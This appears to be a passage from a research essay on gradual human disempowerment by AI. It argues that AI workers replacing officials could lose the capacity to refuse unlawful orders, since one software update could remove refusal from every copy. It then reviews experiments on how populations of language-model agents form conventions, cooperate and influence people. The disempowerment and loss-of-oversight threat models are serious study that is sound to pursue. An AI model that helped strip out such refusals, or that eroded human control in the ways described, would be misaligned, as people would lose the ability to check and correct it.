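Refusing unlawful orders works much like retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma. An official who would refuse such an order may go a whole career without receiving one, so the records show only obedience. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to cooperate, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order would succeed 0.6% of the time. Replacing officials with imitators that never refuse could leave day-to-day government looking the same, but the order would succeed 8% of the time if half were replaced and 60% if nine in ten were.

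The larger argument rests on several premises, the first of which is that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of these states are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is not. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while everyone else works and expects to grow old. The premise is plausible, but its strength is unknown because none of this evidence comes from a society that has replaced most of its workers.

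The argument also assumes that AI workers will not refuse as people do. That depends partly on their developers, who could train them to reject unlawful orders. If a hundred copies all did so, they would stop the order every time, more reliably than a hundred officials do. But whoever controls the software could remove the refusal from every copy in one update, which is impossible with a hundred people.

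Next, competition has to push institutions to replace people even where people would rather they didn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still nominally do it. This is a conjecture about where present habits might lead, and how large the drift would be is unknown.

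The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power, but sees little reason why everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People with money would still decide what culture to pay for. If developers had solved the problem of making AI do what its users want, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite such AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

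I find this convincing as a correction to the conclusion, but it is little comfort to most people. It also depends heavily on the state. Property protects its owners only while somebody enforces their rights, and a tax on AI helps citizens only if the government chooses to spend the revenue on them.

The essay also predicts that the leaders will cooperate, because a few players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if each player would retaliate against a defection. If the leaders hand their negotiations to AI delegates, the outcome depends on whether those delegates retaliate or keep cooperating.

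The author finds a version with more players harder to dismiss. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AI systems that do not seek power but serve people's interests imperfectly. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of their neighbors and come to believe that doing so is good. Humanity's share of resources shrinks, even though each person gains by handing over control.

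Finally, people would have to let all this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the opposition that would slow the change. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so serious conflict over AI could come long before it had displaced most workers. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond.

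Both points are reasonable where the losses are visible, as lost jobs would be, but they apply less well to a lost capacity to refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stays at 100% while imitators spread, and the first sign of trouble is a defector who is already winning. Opposition also depends partly on strikes and refusals, so it would be most effective early, when people have the least to complain about.

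A government could test for this weakness before it mattered by giving clearly unlawful orders, as an exercise, to both officials and the AI systems replacing them, and comparing how often each refuses. It would have to repeat the exercise after every major software update, and someone other than the person giving the orders would have to see the results.

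## What populations of language-model agents do with human conventions

A researcher can fill a whole population with language models in an afternoon, while replacing thousands of drivers or officials would take years. Experiments with such populations show how imitators of people handle conventions among themselves, and a few also vary how many participants are machines.

### What a language model copies

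A language model starts out as a behavior clone of the people who wrote its training text, so it copies what they write about norms, which isn't always what they do. This may help it learn to enforce norms, because novels and advice columns often show people objecting to bad behavior, while driving records seldom show how people respond to a queue-jumper.

In later training, developers usually start with example answers that people write following the developers' instructions, so the model now imitates a much smaller group. They then reward answers that raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, which can favor behavior that is rare among people, such as unfailing politeness. A finished assistant is therefore only partly an imitator, and an experiment on finished assistants alone can't show which part of the training produced a result.

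### How copies agree on a name

In the naming game, players try to agree on a name for something without central coordination. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of one model played it in random pairs. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention a larger population.

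The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with 20 to 40 runs for each model. With all four models, the population settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds, but longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also settled on one letter, at a similar speed.

A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If one letter is slightly more common by chance, it produces more matches, so more agents repeat it.

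### A preference that no single agent shows

In thousands of first choices by single agents, none of the four models showed a clear preference between Q and M, but populations of agents using the same model often did.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

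Claude's result could be chance, since 40 fair coin flips split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. Chance does not plausibly explain the other three results.

For Llama 3.1, the bias appeared at an agent's third encounter. An agent that had tried Q, then M, and failed to match both times chose M again 55% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q again only 15% of the time. Averaged over all histories, agents chose M in 56% of third encounters. At that rate, two agents match on M in 32% of encounters and on Q in 19%, so M's lead grows. A developer who tested only first choices would have missed the bias. The choice of letter is harmless, but the same process could favor one side in a more important convention.

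Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without the later training, using two meaningless strings as names. It showed no preference at first but favored one string 63% of the time by the second encounter, so the bias can arise without the later training.

The later training seems to produce most of the consistency that agents need to form a convention. After one match, the version without that training repeated the name 69% of the time for one string and 47% for the other, compared with 99% for the finished model. After two matches on the string it favored, it chose that string only 78% of the time, and two agents with those odds would match in 65% of encounters. The finished model ran at a setting that makes its likely choices even more likely, but this explains only part of the difference.

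### How many holdouts it takes to change a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) had already measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention among people. In ten online groups, 194 people earned money when they gave a pictured face the same name as their partner did. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

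In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25–31% confederates, most of the other participants were using it. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal threshold.

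Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with populations of models that had already settled on either M or Q. The table gives the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |

The 0% means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. A convention among copies of a model can therefore be much easier or much harder to overturn than one among people, depending on the model and on which convention came first.

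Claude's 21% looks close to the human figure, but the two experiments differed in players' memory and in how a change was counted, and both affect the threshold. Centola and colleagues estimated that people's choices reflected about 9 to 13 past encounters, whereas the models saw three or five. The shorter memory should have made the models easier to tip. Suppose players switch once more than half of the partners they remember have used the new name. If a quarter of all players are committed to that name and nobody else has switched yet, a player who remembers 12 partners reaches that point about one time in 70, and a player who remembers five reaches it one time in ten. But the test for models was stricter, because the researchers counted a change only once nearly every encounter ended in a match.

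If a developer stops updating an imitator and the imitator ignores its own encounters, it acts as a committed agent for whatever convention its training records contain. In the human experiment, committed agents could impose a name on everyone else when they made up a quarter of the population. Imitators that are no longer updated might similarly hold back a change that everyone else wanted, although nobody has tested this directly.

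### Whether the models already know the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may simply be repeating what they have read. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most recognized it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a success. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

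In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models assumed they had a single opponent. If every pair kept the first name it matched on, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 would leave a settled convention for another.

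The reply is persuasive about the bias and the tipping points. The convergence itself is weaker evidence, because the models can state in advance the rule that produces it. But for safety, it matters little whether agents invented a rule or remembered it, as long as they would also follow it outside the laboratory.

A larger study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), suggests that convergence is common but depends partly on details of the setup. Conventions formed in 10 of 12 models. The original setup listed the names in the same order for every agent, which gave them an easy way to agree. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Committed minorities of 20–40% overturned the convention in seven models, while in two others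 even a 40% minority failed to do so.

### Cooperation that starts out human

Agreeing on a name benefits everyone. Cooperation is harder when each agent can gain at the others' expense, as when many people draw on a shared stock that needs time to regrow. In one such game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), if everyone takes too much in a single round, they destroy even a full stock permanently.

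In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which groups of five agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Most groups failed to preserve it, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes. Also in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let successive generations of agents decide how much to give one another. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while populations of GPT-4o did not. These models are now old, and each population consisted of copies of one model.

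Bin Tareaf compared 9,115 runs of model populations with published human results. One game was the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example. People in such experiments cooperate in 20–50% of rounds, but ten of the 12 models cooperated in 73–100% and the other two in 7% or less.

In another game, four agents each received 20 points a round and chose how much to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. People typically give about half their points at first and about 15% by the end. In the first round, eight of the 11 models with enough data were close to the human figure, so a one-round test would have rated most of them as good imitators. By the tenth round, none was close. Seven models were giving more than at the start, three the same amount and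 one less.

An imitator can punish others and still fail to uphold a norm. Bin Tareaf also let the agents, which had been more generous than people, punish one another by paying 1 point to take 3 from another player. This option usually raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, in one case by about half of an agent's points. The more a model spent on punishment, the more its contributions tended to fall. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

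The results also depended heavily on wording. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model. Asking another model to reason step by step cut cooperation by 99 points. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and current leading models may be less sensitive. Still, a cooperation rate from one prompt is weak evidence about what a model will do elsewhere.

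### Two roads and a warning

The clearest evidence on the share of agents comes from a traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In each round, commuters choose between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the fraction of commuters on that road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

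Before each round, the commuters receive a tip naming the road that was less crowded last time. When 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini received only the tip, their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch. Nearly all the agents avoided the recommended road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. This happened in all ten runs and lasted for 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

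Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, so the roads stayed balanced. About one person in 11 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents, testing eight groups at each ratio. The table gives average trip times in minutes, all from runs with the warning.

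| Agents among 20 commuters | Everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | none |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | about 96 | none | about 96 |

The agents avoided the recommended road at every share, but people learned to take it. If a share $p$ of commuters are agents and all of them take the same road, people can balance the traffic only while $p$ is at most one half. Above that, even if everyone else takes the other road, the average trip is

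$$T(p)=60+160\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

This gives 70 minutes at 75%, close to the measured 71. A city that watched only the average would see no problem until agents made up more than half of the traffic. But at exactly half, the agents' trips were already nine minutes longer than the people's, so their owners would be losing time.

Like human drivers who brake for an automated car's mistake, the people in this game made the system safer for the agents, and they also benefited from doing so. But in the turn-taking experiments, people stopped giving way once automatic steering protected them. So whether human adaptation helps or harms depends on the incentives.

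The effect varied by model. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by 3 to 5 minutes. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its trips under the warning to 70–75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its usual reasoning on, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so a newer model or more reasoning does not guarantee better coordination. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the mistake.

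### When people move toward the models

People in the traffic game did the opposite of what the agents did, but when the goal is to agree, people may adopt the agents' conventions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 24 to describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Some participants were copies of a Qwen model. In each round, participants worked in random pairs and earned more when their descriptions were more similar. The last column gives the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

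| Share of agents | People in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

When language-model agents made up 12.5% of the group, the group agreed on a human style of description, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When they made up 75%, it agreed just as well, but on words such as "triangle" and "square", and the people were less satisfied with the result. At shares in between, neither side fully adapted to the other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found something similar in pairs, where people often proposed conventions that their AI partners did not adopt.

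Judging by the numbers of participants, there was only one group at each share, so the rise and fall could partly reflect differences between groups. In another group with 33.3% agents, which used a smaller model, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. The smaller model may have been less consistent, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or that group may have found agreement easier.

The evidence is clearer that people moved toward the agents. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people's descriptions shifted further toward the agents' original ones than the agents' descriptions shifted toward people's. At 75%, the agents wrote three quarters of the text, so the group's vocabulary alone would not have shown that people had changed. But the group's descriptions also scored only 0.05 on a scale for comparisons with real things, against 0.80 in the group with few agents. If the six people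 had kept calling the shape a rabbit, the score would have been about 0.2, so most of them must have stopped, at least until the game ended.

Outside the laboratory, machine text makes changes in human conventions much harder to measure. Suppose people use a word in 1 of every 1,000 documents and models use it in 50 of every 1,000. If models write a tenth of all documents, the word's overall frequency rises almost sixfold, even though no person has changed how often they use it. Later models then train on this mix of human and machine text.

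Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people have adopted a model's vocabulary. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. But speakers may have read from scripts that a model helped to write. Unscripted conversation would be more convincing, especially if researchers followed the same speakers over time.

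In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers given story ideas by a model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. The model supplied some of the content, so the similarity does not show that the writers would think more alike without the model.

The change in people's conduct is easier to see with dishonesty. In experiments published by Nils Köbis and colleagues in 2025, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and only had to choose between accuracy and profit as its goal, fewer than one in five were honest. Delegating to a machine changed how people chose in this task. The experiments do not show that they became less honest in the rest of their lives, but if people delegate more tasks, more of their conduct will take place under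 these conditions.

### Whether a shared name is a norm

In all these games, agents play for only tens of rounds with a few past encounters in their prompts, whereas people keep norms for years and remember who broke them. The naming game also gives agents no reason to cheat. An agent that uses the wrong name loses points along with its partner, so nobody has to enforce the convention. This is more like driving on the right than waiting in a queue, where someone who cuts in gains and someone else has to object.

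*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for telling norms from other regularities. Behavior in the group has to become more uniform. The regularity has to depend on agents rewarding or punishing one another, now or in the past. And similar groups must be able to settle on different outcomes, as countries have with which side of the road to drive on.

The naming game clearly passes the first test. Whether it passes the third depends on which names the agents can choose. Llama 3 populations settled on M over Q in all 40 runs, so on this evidence the outcome was fixed in advance and would not count as a norm. When the names were F and J, populations of the same model settled on F in 24 runs and J in 16, so the game passes with that pair.

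The second test is harder to judge because the rewards exist only as points in the prompt. Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments with stakes written into the prompt can't reveal what language models act as if they care about without such instructions. The naming experiments therefore show that models can coordinate when told that matching earns points, but not that they would defend a convention against someone who gains by breaking it.

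Other kinds of program do defend conventions. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and used temporary price wars to punish any that undercut the others. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on a range of prices. This is much closer to an enforced norm than the naming game is, but in a real market it would mean higher prices for customers.
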